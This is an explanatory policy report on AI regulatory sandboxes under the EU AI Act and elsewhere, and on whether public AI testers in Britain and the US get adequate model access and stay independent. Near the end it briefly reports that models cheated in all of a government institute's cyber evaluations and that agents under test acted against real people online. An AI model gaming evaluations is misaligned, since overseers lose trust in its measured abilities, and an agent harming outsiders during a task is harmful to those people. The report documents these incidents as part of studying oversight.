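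The protection under the AI Act itself may have little practical value. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin when a firm puts its product on the market or into service. A sandbox trial takes place before then, so a firm testing in its own laboratory may not yet have any duties under the Act that it could breach.

Protection from fines under data protection law could matter more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as soon as a firm uses personal data, even for an experiment, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for serious infringements. But the AI Act also says that it does not affect the powers of data protection authorities. A court might have to decide whether the Act can stop those authorities from issuing a fine. Until then, a cautious firm would want the data protection authority's position in writing before it begins.

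Firms remain liable for harm they cause in a sandbox. If the loan software wrongly rejects an applicant during a live trial and the applicant loses money as a result, the applicant can seek compensation under the ordinary liability rules. Critics worry that this will put firms off, but exempting firms from liability looks worse, because members of the public would then pay for a company's experiment. Insurance could spread the cost. Where liability depends on fault, the Act does not settle whether a firm that followed its approved plan has taken enough care.

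Article 59 makes a separate exception for personal data. Under the GDPR, a firm that has collected personal data for one purpose usually cannot use it for an unrelated one. In a sandbox, the firm may reuse lawfully collected data to develop, train and test an AI system, but only if the system serves a substantial public interest in one of several areas, including public health and safety, the environment, energy, transport, critical infrastructure and public services.

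The data must also be necessary to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and the firm must show that anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data would not be sufficient. Prighter's *Chapter 6*, a copy of this part of the Act, also requires the firm to keep the data in a separate, protected environment, limit access to authorised people and delete it afterwards. The processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned.

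Software that predicts demand for ambulances from old hospital records might qualify. The start-up's loan software almost certainly would not, because its main purpose is commercial. It would need another legal basis for its training data, regardless of its sandbox plan.

### Testing on real people outside a sandbox

Article 60 also allows a firm to temporarily test a high-risk system on real people, for the system's intended purpose, without joining a sandbox. The test does not count as putting the system on the market, so the firm can run it before completing a conformity assessment. The Act's bans on certain practices, such as some forms of manipulation, still apply during the test.

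The firm submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit decision (The Art of Service, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*). The firm must also register the test in an EU database.

People who take part must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test. In that case the test must not negatively affect the people involved, and the tester must delete their data afterwards. The article also requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A bank testing the loan software would therefore need staff who could overrule a refusal.

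| | In a sandbox (Article 57) | Outside a sandbox (Article 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the authority | Advises and supervises | Approves the plan, then inspects |
| Other regulators | Must take part where their laws apply | No general duty to involve them |
| Length | Set in the plan | Six months, with one extension of up to six months |
| Protection from fines | Yes, on the conditions above | None |
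| Liability for harm | Stays with the firm | Stays with the firm |
| Reports | Exit report for the firm, public annual reports by the authority | The firm notifies the authority of the outcome; no exit or annual report |

A start-up that does not know whether its software meets the Act needs the advice a sandbox provides. One that is already confident of complying may prefer to test outside a sandbox, which is quicker and also lets it try the product on customers. Regulators probably learn less from these tests, because the firm must tell the authority the final outcome but nobody has to write an exit report or an annual report on the lessons.

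A high-risk system tested live inside a sandbox must also meet most of the Article 60 conditions, including consent, but the authority can allow the trial to run beyond the time limit.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The original Act required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to make the Act easier to apply, came into force and moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, acknowledges that countries had been slow to set up the authorities the Act requires.

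The new deadline leaves little time before the main duties begin. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), a guide from a trade association for small technology firms, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will give firms only four months of help before that date. Judging by financial sandboxes, few trials would finish in time. A firm whose product is not yet on sale can wait for its result, but it loses sales in the meantime.

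The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to run a sandbox for the whole EU. Under the original proposal, this would have been available from 2028, according to the law firm CMS, but the final text gives no date and does not require the Office to create one. Small firms and "small mid-caps", which are slightly too large to count legally as small businesses, would get priority.

That priority may not help many small companies. The EU sandbox is open only to systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly products built on the developer's own model, and AI used in the largest online platforms and search engines. A start-up that builds its loan software on another company's model would have to use a national sandbox. A small company that trains its own language model and sells a tutoring program based on it could apply to the AI Office, but few small companies can afford to train such a model.

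ACT expects the wider testing opportunities to help firms in health, finance and education, provided the EU sandbox is accessible. For health technology, the changes to Article 60 look more promising than the sandbox. AI in medical devices is outside the AI Office's remit, but the Omnibus now lets developers test it in real-world conditions. Article 60 previously covered only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It now also covers AI in products under many of the EU's product safety laws.

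A new Article 60a covers products under a separate group of laws, including those on cars, trains and aircraft. Member states may allow real-world tests of AI in these products if they first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. The framework must include most of the Article 60 safeguards. It does not have to include the rule that people can reverse the system's decisions, which would make little sense for actions that cannot be undone, such as a car braking.

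For live trials inside a sandbox, the amended Article 57 also combines the sandbox plan and the real-world testing plan in one document. Lawyers had been unsure whether firms running such trials needed both.

### Spain's pilot and the other national schemes

Spain launched a pilot sandbox in 2022, two years before the AI Act came into force, and opened it to high-risk systems by royal decree. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that twelve such systems took part and that Spain published guidelines on the Act in December 2025.

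The guidelines are probably the pilot's most useful product, since they can help thousands of firms that never took part. They also support part of Hidalgo's argument, because a regulator that has worked on real systems can give more practical advice than one that has only read the law. But twelve systems are a small sample for rules that cover uses as different as exam marking and border control. The guidelines also appeared more than three years after the pilot's launch, and some of the law changed seven months later. For example, the Omnibus extended a simplified form of quality management from the very smallest firms to other small and medium-sized ones, so advice on that subject may need updating.

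France and Denmark run related sandboxes under data protection law, and many of the projects in them use AI. Participants get advice on the GDPR, but the regulator cannot exempt them from it. For this reason, the French authority calls its scheme a "sandbox" and avoids the word "regulatory". Such a scheme would need a wider remit to count as a regulatory sandbox under the AI Act, because the authority would also have to advise on the Act's rules for AI systems.

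A member state can set up a sandbox with other member states or join an existing one that offers its firms equivalent coverage. This could especially suit small countries, which might otherwise have to hire specialists for a handful of applicants a year. The AI Office must publish a list of planned and existing sandboxes, so firms should be able to see where they can apply.

### The Council Recommendation of December 2026

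The EU also wants countries to use sandboxes for products other than AI. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a non-binding Council Recommendation on common principles for sandboxes, alongside its European Innovation Act. Member states agreed on the text on 4 December.

*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) summarises the Council's statement on the agreed text, which calls for governments to set clear conditions for taking part. These could cover who may apply, who is liable for damage, how authorities protect confidential information, and how a firm moves from the trial to the market. Governments should also have a procedure for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. The text encourages cross-border sandboxes, with an agreement on what each country's authority is responsible for.

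The Recommendation goes further than the AI Act by proposing temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, whereas the AI Act mainly offers protection from fines. But according to the Commission's description, carried by the Norwegian legal site Europalov, the new framework applies only to areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, so it does not change the rules for AI sandboxes. It could still help an AI firm whose main obstacle is a national law. For example, the maker of a delivery robot might need an exemption from local traffic rules, which an AI sandbox does not offer.

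In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) thinks the proposal is more ambitious than it looks and calls it a "quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification", in which lawmakers would learn from national experiments which rules they could simplify. That would require good evidence from the experiments. According to a Dutch government briefing, 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), the Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for the proposal itself. The agreed text does, however, encourage the Commission and member states to write joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes.

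## Public testbeds, and sandboxes outside the EU

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm works with officials who know the law, but it usually has to find its own place to test. A start-up with a working prototype may have no hospital ward, factory line or field to try it in. *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, an article on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, describes access to such places as often limited and costly, especially for small firms. Public testbeds are meant to provide that access.

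A testbed gives a firm access to equipment, data, a real or simulated site, and staff who know how to run a trial. It does not change the firm's legal duties, because the universities, hospitals and research institutes that typically run testbeds cannot interpret or suspend the law for a firm. The firm can use measurements from the trial as evidence that its product meets the rules, but it remains responsible if the product does not.

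### The EU's four testing facilities

The EU has four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, each a network of sites: TEF-Health, agrifoodTEF for farming and food, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing, and CitCom.ai for cities. The Commission, member states and 128 partners launched them in June 2023, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions for healthcare, food, industry*. The Charité hospital in Berlin coordinates TEF-Health, which has 52 partners in nine countries (Health Data Hub's *TEF-Health*).

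The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* puts the budget at €40 million to €60 million per facility and more than €220 million in total. Over five years, that averages about €11 million a year for each facility. Half the money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, and the rest comes from other EU funds, national or regional governments, and the partners.

The facilities accept products at technology readiness levels 6 to 8, on a scale from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system in normal use), so a firm needs at least a working prototype. The maker of a weeding robot, for example, might agree with agrifoodTEF's staff on what to measure, run the robot on a working farm in wet and dry soil, and count the weeds it removes and the crops it damages. A laboratory test would miss many of the problems that wet soil causes.

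The facilities' prices vary. In b2match's *Innovat&Match Brokerage Event 2025* (2025), an AI-MATTERS partner offers start-ups and small firms free testing, validation and technical support, including trials on production lines. LNE, the French national testing laboratory, describes the services across all four facilities as subsidised. It says they help small firms prepare for the AI Act and can lead to CE marking, the label a manufacturer uses to declare that a product meets EU rules. The facilities can also provide the technical side of a regulatory sandbox, while a national authority supervises.

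TEF-Health began as a five-year project in January 2023, so on its original schedule it ends around the start of 2028. The AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, begin in August 2028. Unless governments extend the funding, the subsidised tests will stop just before many health firms need the results.

American public testbeds serve researchers and model developers more than firms with a finished product. NIST has a facility for grading models, and Argonne National Laboratory, part of the Department of Energy, gives researchers time on experimental AI computers from several manufacturers.

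### From advice to waivers

Sandboxes outside the EU differ most in how much relief they give from the law. They range from those where the regulator only advises to those where the government suspends a rule for the length of the trial.

| Scheme | Legal basis | Relief from rules | Participants | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock, Britain | Existing medical device law | None | 11 in two phases | Third phase open since October 2026 |
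| AI Live Testing, Britain | Existing financial rules | Mainly advice, with individual waivers possible | 15 places in two groups | Tests due to finish by the end of 2026 |
| Global AI Assurance Sandbox, Singapore | Voluntary, no special law | None | 17 firms and 16 testers in the 2025 pilot | Launched July 2025 |
| AI Learning Laboratory, Utah | State law of 2024 | Lighter penalties or waivers, by agreement | At least two agreements by January 2026 | Running in January 2026 |
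| Texas sandbox | State law of 2025 | Waivers for up to 36 months | Not given | In law since January 2026 |
| SANDBOX Act, US | Federal bill of September 2025 | Two-year waivers, renewable up to ten years in total | None | Proposed |
| AI Growth Lab, Britain | Needs new primary legislation | Time-limited exemptions | None | Planned |

### Britain's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock for software that counts as a medical device. It planned to recruit up to four candidates for the second phase, but received 51 applications and accepted seven. Participation is free, but candidates must pay for their own studies and find their own data, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 application*. The agency contributes expertise, which makes the scheme far cheaper than a testbed. The third phase has £3.6 million for three years, according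 to the MHRA.

One of the seven products was TORTUS, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The MHRA wanted to know when such a tool goes beyond note-taking and starts to influence diagnosis, because it would then belong in a higher risk class and need stronger evidence. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes what happened.

The company and the agency first agreed on a test plan for two safeguards. One, called the Shell, finds and removes invented content from the model's output. The other, the Context Guardrail, is meant to stop people manipulating the model into doing things outside its purpose. Both worked in a virtual environment. The company then ran the software in its normal setting, but did not use the output in decisions about patients. The Shell still worked, but the Context Guardrail made no significant difference because real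 users were not trying to manipulate the model.

With no guardrails active, about 39% of the model's real-world notes contained something outside the product's stated purpose. With guardrails, the share was 20%. That drop is hard to reconcile with the finding that the Context Guardrail had no significant effect, unless the figures also cover other controls.

Doctors, regulators and other experts then discussed the results in a workshop. TORTUS had a precision of 0.989, which can be read as roughly 11 errors in every 1,000 items. Some of the agency's advisers wanted fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted they could not promise that accuracy themselves. Participants also worried that doctors would check the notes less carefully as they came to trust them. The agency concluded that human review can weaken over a product's life, so a manufacturer that relies on it as a safeguard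 should monitor it.

Another candidate, the weight-loss company Numan, took part only in a workshop. Its software combined features that each seemed harmless, such as remembering a user's history and tailoring advice to a condition, but participants thought the combination looked like a medical device. A firm that checks each new feature separately could turn its product into a medical device without noticing.

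MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* makes clear that the companies ran all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the data themselves, which is a reason for caution about the favourable results. The 39% figure is easier to believe, because a company has little reason to exaggerate how often its product strays.

The agency recommended new guidance on several subjects, including plans that let a manufacturer agree in advance which updates it may make without a new assessment. But the Airlock's reports are not formal guidance. An outside evaluation by the research agency Woodnewton found participants very satisfied with the programme and impatient for it to produce clearer rules. Technical experts thought tests needed six to twelve months, but the second phase had allowed about five. MHRA's *AI Airlock* promises longer tests in the third phase, which will focus on monitoring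 devices after they go on sale.

### Live testing in British finance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) works with firms that are about to use AI on real customers through its *AI Live Testing* scheme. The scheme grew out of a complaint that financial firms build promising prototypes but never launch them. In the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), respondents blamed regulatory uncertainty and skills shortages. Some also pointed out that senior managers are personally accountable for taking "reasonable steps", and that nobody had told them which steps are reasonable for AI. Only 15 of the 67 respondents were firms that the FCA regulates.

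The scheme has three stages. The firm and the FCA first discuss the system and its main risks. They then review how the firm plans to test for those risks, with help from Advai, an AI testing company. Finally, the firm runs the system in the live market and both sides assess the results. A bank testing an assistant that suggests investments, for example, would need to decide beforehand what counts as a bad suggestion and how many it will tolerate. Respondents had asked about such thresholds, including whether 90% accuracy is enough or a firm should aim for 95%.

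The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* rules out certifying any system but allows individual guidance, waivers or changes to requirements "where appropriate". The FCA also runs a "Supercharged Sandbox", which supplies computing power and artificial data for earlier-stage experiments and is closer to a testbed.

Seven firms joined the first group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Eight joined the second, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, and Scottish Widows took part in both. Their projects range from detecting money laundering to letting AI agents make payments. The FCA planned to publish its evaluation by the end of 2026 but later moved the date to the first quarter of 2027 (FCA, 2026). Until then, outsiders cannot judge whether live testing found problems that earlier tests missed.

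### Singapore's matching scheme

In Singapore's sandbox, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that the authority set up, pair firms that use AI with specialist testing companies. Many firms that use AI do not know how to test it, and the testing companies lack access to real products. The pilot in early 2025 paired 17 organisations with 16 testing companies.

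The pilot's report, published in May 2025, advised testers to concentrate on the risks of the particular use, because general benchmarks often miss them, and to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. It also found that realistic test data rarely exists in advance. The scheme offers no exemption from any law. It aims to build a market for testing, and a firm could use the same tester again without the government's help.

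### Waivers in Utah, Texas and Congress

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 lets a state office sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with firms. The first gave ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers, time to correct a breach before facing a penalty. A much more permissive agreement, announced in January 2026, lets Doctronic's software renew routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, once doctors have reviewed the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

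Texas created its sandbox through the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. A firm can test a product for up to 36 months without a licence that state law would otherwise require, and the attorney general cannot prosecute it for breaking a rule that the state has waived. The firm must report every quarter and cannot get a waiver from the act's own bans, such as the one on AI designed to encourage self-harm.

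A US state can waive only its own laws, and many rules on medicines, aircraft and finance are federal. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let firms apply to the White House science office for waivers from federal rules, and the agency responsible for each rule would review the request.

### Britain's AI Growth Lab and the case for waivers

The British government wants similar powers across the whole economy. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) proposed that ministers create sandboxes for particular problems, each with its own exemptions, safeguards and time limit. Either a central body or the relevant regulators would run them. The government intends some protections to be "red lines" that no sandbox could relax, including those for consumer rights, safety, workers' rights and intellectual property.

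The government plans to obtain the powers through the Regulating for Growth Bill, which it announced in May 2026. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses from July, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), from September, both still describe the scheme in the future tense.

Supporters of waivers point out that advice cannot help a firm when the law forbids its product. British rules on medical radiation require a registered professional to take legal responsibility for interpreting a scan. Software may flag a possible tumour, but it may not report on a scan on its own, however accurate it becomes. An advisory sandbox could only explain this to the firm. A waiver would let a hospital test, under supervision, whether the software is as safe as a radiologist. DSIT argues that the people who wrote many such rules assumed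 a person would do the work and never meant to keep AI out.

Supporters also think that ordinary reform is too slow. Parliament can take years to change a rule, often without evidence, because the old rule prevents anybody from gathering it. A trial under a waiver would supply that evidence. If the trial went well, ministers could make the change permanent through secondary legislation. The firm would then not have to withdraw its product when the trial ended, and its competitors could use the new rule too.

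Another argument concerns incentives. Kingman and Vadera (2026) write in *Taming Leviathan*, a paper for King's College London, that governments face constant pressure to add rules while businesses, consumers and public services bear the cost. They cite surveys in which the smallest firms spend about eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. On this view, old rules protect established companies, and a route to market for newcomers would restore some competition.

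Ministers also warn that other countries are moving faster and that slow regulation is "undermining the UK's competitive edge" against the United States, China, Singapore and Canada, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. They deny that they want weaker protection. The bill "is not about deregulation", according to a government statement in the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026). The idea also has support outside the governing party. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes called the lab "an excellent intervention" in a House of Lords exchange published by Parallel Parliament (2026).

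DSIT's figures are less persuasive than its examples. It expects participating companies to attract 6.6 times as much investment as they would without a sandbox, and it reports that the FCA's innovation programme brought products to market 40% faster than standard authorisation. That programme includes advice and other support besides the sandbox, so the 40% does not measure the effect of the waivers alone.

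## Is voluntary access enough, and can a public tester stay independent?

The British and American testers examine frontier models because developers let them, and both work inside governments that want good relations with those developers. Critics say that developers may not give testers what they need unless the law requires it, and that a tester that relies on goodwill and political favour may find it hard to report bad news. These problems need different remedies, because a legal right to test models would not protect a tester's director from dismissal, and making a tester independent would not stop developers from refusing it access.

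### What developers have shared

The voluntary system started badly. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, companies agreed that Britain's new institute could test their models before release. Politico then reported that the institute could not get access to some of the models, and Computer Weekly says the House of Commons science committee raised concerns about this shortly before the 2024 general election. Professional Security's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused. Bad publicity is almost the only penalty in a voluntary system, and it works best on companies that advertise their concern for safety.

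Access improved as developers signed agreements with both governments. In July 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). These are three of the most important developers, but the list does not include Meta or xAI.

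Two months later, Anthropic for the first time released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute reportedly did not get these models either, because the White House had asked both companies to wait until American officials had tested them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). On 12 October, Narayan said that the institute would keep its access to models before release (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

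In the second case, the developers' own government had intervened, so this was not simply a refusal by the developers. The same may be true of the first case, since a senior American official told Politico that holding models back for US review was the policy for "every new frontier model". Either way, the institute lost access even though it had done nothing to lose the companies' trust, so being useful to developers was not enough to secure access.

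### How deep the access goes

A tester can get a model before release and still learn little from it if access is limited. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends standard terms for three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send the model requests and read its answers. With white-box access, they can also examine its weights and inner workings. Grey-box access lies in between. The British institute mostly works through an API, near the black-box end, though developers sometimes remove safeguards for it. Over four days in July 2026, it ran 122 cyber tests on agents built on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the developers' cyber filters switched off.

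Even with the filters off, the tester depends on the developer for much of what it knows. For example, a tester that reaches a model through an API largely has to trust the company that customers will get the same model.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based on how much an assessor can establish without taking the company's word for it. They place the best current practice at the first level. They recommend that the leading developers soon move to the second, where assessors see more private information and examine how the whole company manages risk, including its own use of unreleased models. At the fourth level, assessors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an assessment at the third or fourth level, so no company could comply with a law that required one today.

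The length of access is harder to establish than its depth. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. When a company states in its model report that a government institute tested the model, the test could therefore have been three days with a restricted version or a month with the safeguards off.

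Companies have a good reason to limit access, since each outsider with a copy of the weights gives spies another person to steal them from. RUSI's paper still recommends that security concerns not block evaluations that matter for safety. For instance, testers can work on the developer's premises so that the weights never leave the building.

### Should Britain make access compulsory?

Two parliamentary committees called for new AI laws in autumn 2026, for different reasons. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It was mainly concerned with AI already in use, such as software that profiles prisoners or flags workers for discipline, and with people who cannot get redress when AI harms them. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement",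 according to the committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Such a regulator would not necessarily test frontier models before release.

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued for a right of access in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised the institute's work but found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give access before release, disclose incidents, or act when their own safety assessments differ from the government's. It listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

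Supporters disagree about who should hold such powers. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn the institute into an independent regulator and says the government has already promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. Making the institute a regulator would put its technical experts in charge of enforcement, but developers could no longer show it a weakness without fearing a penalty. A separate regulator that drew on the institute's advice would preserve more of the developers' trust. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a third option, in which ministers would hold interim powers while the science of testing matured.

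The government justifies waiting partly by the kind of technology AI is. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan why Britain did not require prior approval for AI as it does for medicines. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet (evidence published as Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In most areas, regulators check whether a product obeys the law after its release, and the institute also assesses the most powerful models beforehand.

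That approach works well for harms that a company can correct or pay for. For example, a company can withdraw a biased recruitment tool and compensate its victims. The approach works much less well for an open-weight model that helps people build biological weapons, because nobody can recall the copies. The comparison with medicines is closer for such models, and the Business Committee lists irreversible releases as a separate gap.

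Narayan has since become more open to legislation and did not rule it out in July. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, responded to the summer's incidents with money for biosecurity and incident response but no power to demand access. Two days later, reports appeared that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1. On 23 September Narayan wrote to the Business Committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

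Opponents of compulsion warn that it would reduce trust and slow testing. A developer under a legal duty may hand over only what the law requires, after its lawyers have checked it, whereas a willing partner might offer an early version and an engineer to explain it. Parliament would also have to define what testers may see. eWeek points out that a law would need to specify whether it covers only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection. If it covered only the base model, testers could miss the abilities that matter most.

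A government can reduce these drawbacks by trying talks before using the power, as the European AI Office does before making formal requests. The limits of British jurisdiction are a bigger problem. The Business Committee itself notes that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there, but a company might then delay its British launch, and British users could still download a free open-weight model.

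A British law would also have given Anthropic and OpenAI a legal duty that conflicted with Washington's request that September. It might still have helped the institute, because a company can decline a request more easily when it can point to a law. It might equally have led the companies to delay their British launch. A narrow legal duty to provide access before a British release, with access normally arranged through talks, looks better than relying on goodwill alone, but it would not free the institute from American politics.

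A public log could settle much of the disagreement about access. For each major model, it would record when testers received the model, how long they had before release, which safeguards the developer removed, and which requests the developer refused. The EU offers a comparison, since its AI Office has been able to demand access since August 2026. If the Office gets the same models earlier or in more depth than the British institute does, it will be hard to argue that voluntary access works better than legal powers. If the British institute continues to get better access, ministers will have a good reason to wait. The comparison will be fair only when the Office has enough skilled staff to use its powers.

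### The American center in 2026

The American center's difficulties in 2026 came instead from its own government. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes most of them. In April the center hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

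Meanwhile, the White House was taking a larger part in running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that around April Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that by November staff had been told to report informally to a White House office.

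Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please technology companies. The arrangement also creates a conflict over access, because Cairncross's office reportedly asked developers to keep new models from British testers.

The center belongs to a department whose secretary serves at the president's pleasure, so it never had the independence of a court or an auditor. Lutnick had already used its first report on DeepSeek to promote American AI. Moving its officials to the White House therefore shortens an existing chain of command. The rapid dismissal of a director is more worrying, because any successor can see how insecure the job is.

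The halt in publication was also less complete than the November report suggested. NIST launched its new evaluation platform on 27 July, as Kelley reported, and the center published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on 17 September, after Congress had begun asking questions. NIST has also issued its draft guidance on uplift studies. But one of these releases concerns a foreign competitor and the others concern methods, so none would embarrass an American developer. The center can still publish, but it is unclear whether it could publish an unfavourable finding about a company the administration supports.

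Political pressure is only one possible explanation for the missing reports. Agreements with developers may require confidentiality, and an organisation with about $10 million a year and no permanent director could have fallen behind. Congress could find out by asking for a list of every evaluation the center completed in 2026, with completion dates and the reasons any were not published. If the center had withheld finished reports on American models while publishing reports on Chinese ones, the critics would have strong evidence. If it had no such unpublished reports, a staff shortage would be the more likely cause.

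### Can closeness to power help?

Some people argue that the center will gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. The White House official quoted by The Information gave a more practical reason, that coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult. Both arguments are plausible. Officials who decide how to respond to a dangerous model need the test results quickly, and a small office several levels down in another department can easily be overlooked.

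Britain provides some evidence that closeness to government can help a public tester get warnings to the head of government and the public faster than most technical bodies do. Its institute has been part of the Cabinet Office since July 2026. On 29 November its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Burnham read parts of the letter to senior MPs the next day and promised to publish it, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

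The letter was an easy test of independence, though, because it warned about the industry as a whole and reached Burnham just as he was setting out new principles for AI safety. A finding that named one company or contradicted a minister would be harder to publish. In its trends report, for example, the institute did not name the system with the weakest safeguards. It has been more open about its own failings. When its agents acted against real people and organisations during a test, it stopped the work, investigated and published the results.

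Independence from industry is separate from independence from ministers. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (September 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected to Matt Clifford's new lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. ARIA does not test frontier models, so this does not compromise the institute's results, but it shows how small the circle of experts is.

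Brundage and colleagues recommend that assessors disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between an AI company and an auditing job, in either direction. If the British institute applied a waiting period strictly, it would shut out many of the people who understand frontier models best. It would lose much less of this expertise by requiring disclosure and barring staff from testing a former employer's models.

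### Who should check the NSA?

The sharpest dispute about independence in the United States concerns the NSA's director, who helps set the classified standard for dangerous cyber ability and also decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu raised the issue for the Federation of American Scientists.

Public bodies often combine these two roles without losing people's trust. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for cars and also crash-tests them. It shares the crash data, so manufacturers and researchers can challenge its conclusions. The NSA's tests are classified, so the problem is that it combines the two roles in secret. An outside assessor with security clearance would partly substitute for publication.

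Some mistakes would happen by chance. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it completes 50% of the tasks, and the standard error of the score is five percentage points. A model whose true rate is 47% would reach the threshold about 27% of the time. A second team with its own tasks could show that the model was a borderline case. The team could also find more serious faults in the first test, such as tasks that resemble no real attack or a scaffold too weak to show the model's full ability.

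Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers as the assessors. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a center run by the non-profit MITRE. They already have secure buildings and specialists in AI and cybersecurity. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services for federal use.

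The centers work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so the proposal would improve the technical quality of the decisions more than their independence. The centers would be freer to disagree if they could also send their findings to the congressional intelligence committees. Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and money but considers both manageable. In a voluntary scheme, however, a developer in a hurry can decline to take part if the process gets longer.

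The NSA could test whether the extra step is worthwhile by giving two of the centers the same dozen models, without revealing its own verdicts, and comparing the results. Frequent disagreement, especially about models far from the threshold, would mean the standard or the testing was faulty. The agency could publish the rate of agreement without disclosing any test questions.

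## Can the test results be relied on, and can the tests be run safely?

Access and independence are of little use if the tests produce wrong results or harm people. In 2026 the British institute (AISI) had both problems. On 21 July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A few days later, agents it was testing began to act against real people on the internet.

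### How far chance affects a score

Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 3 of 10 attempts. Its score is 30%, but over thousands of attempts its success rate might be quite different. Statisticians can estimate the plausible range with a Wilson interval. If p is the observed share of successes, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

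For 3 successes in 10 attempts, this gives a range of roughly 11% to 60%, and for 30 in 100, about 22% to 40%. If a government treated a 50% success rate as dangerous, it could tell from the hundred attempts that the model was below that threshold, but not from the ten.

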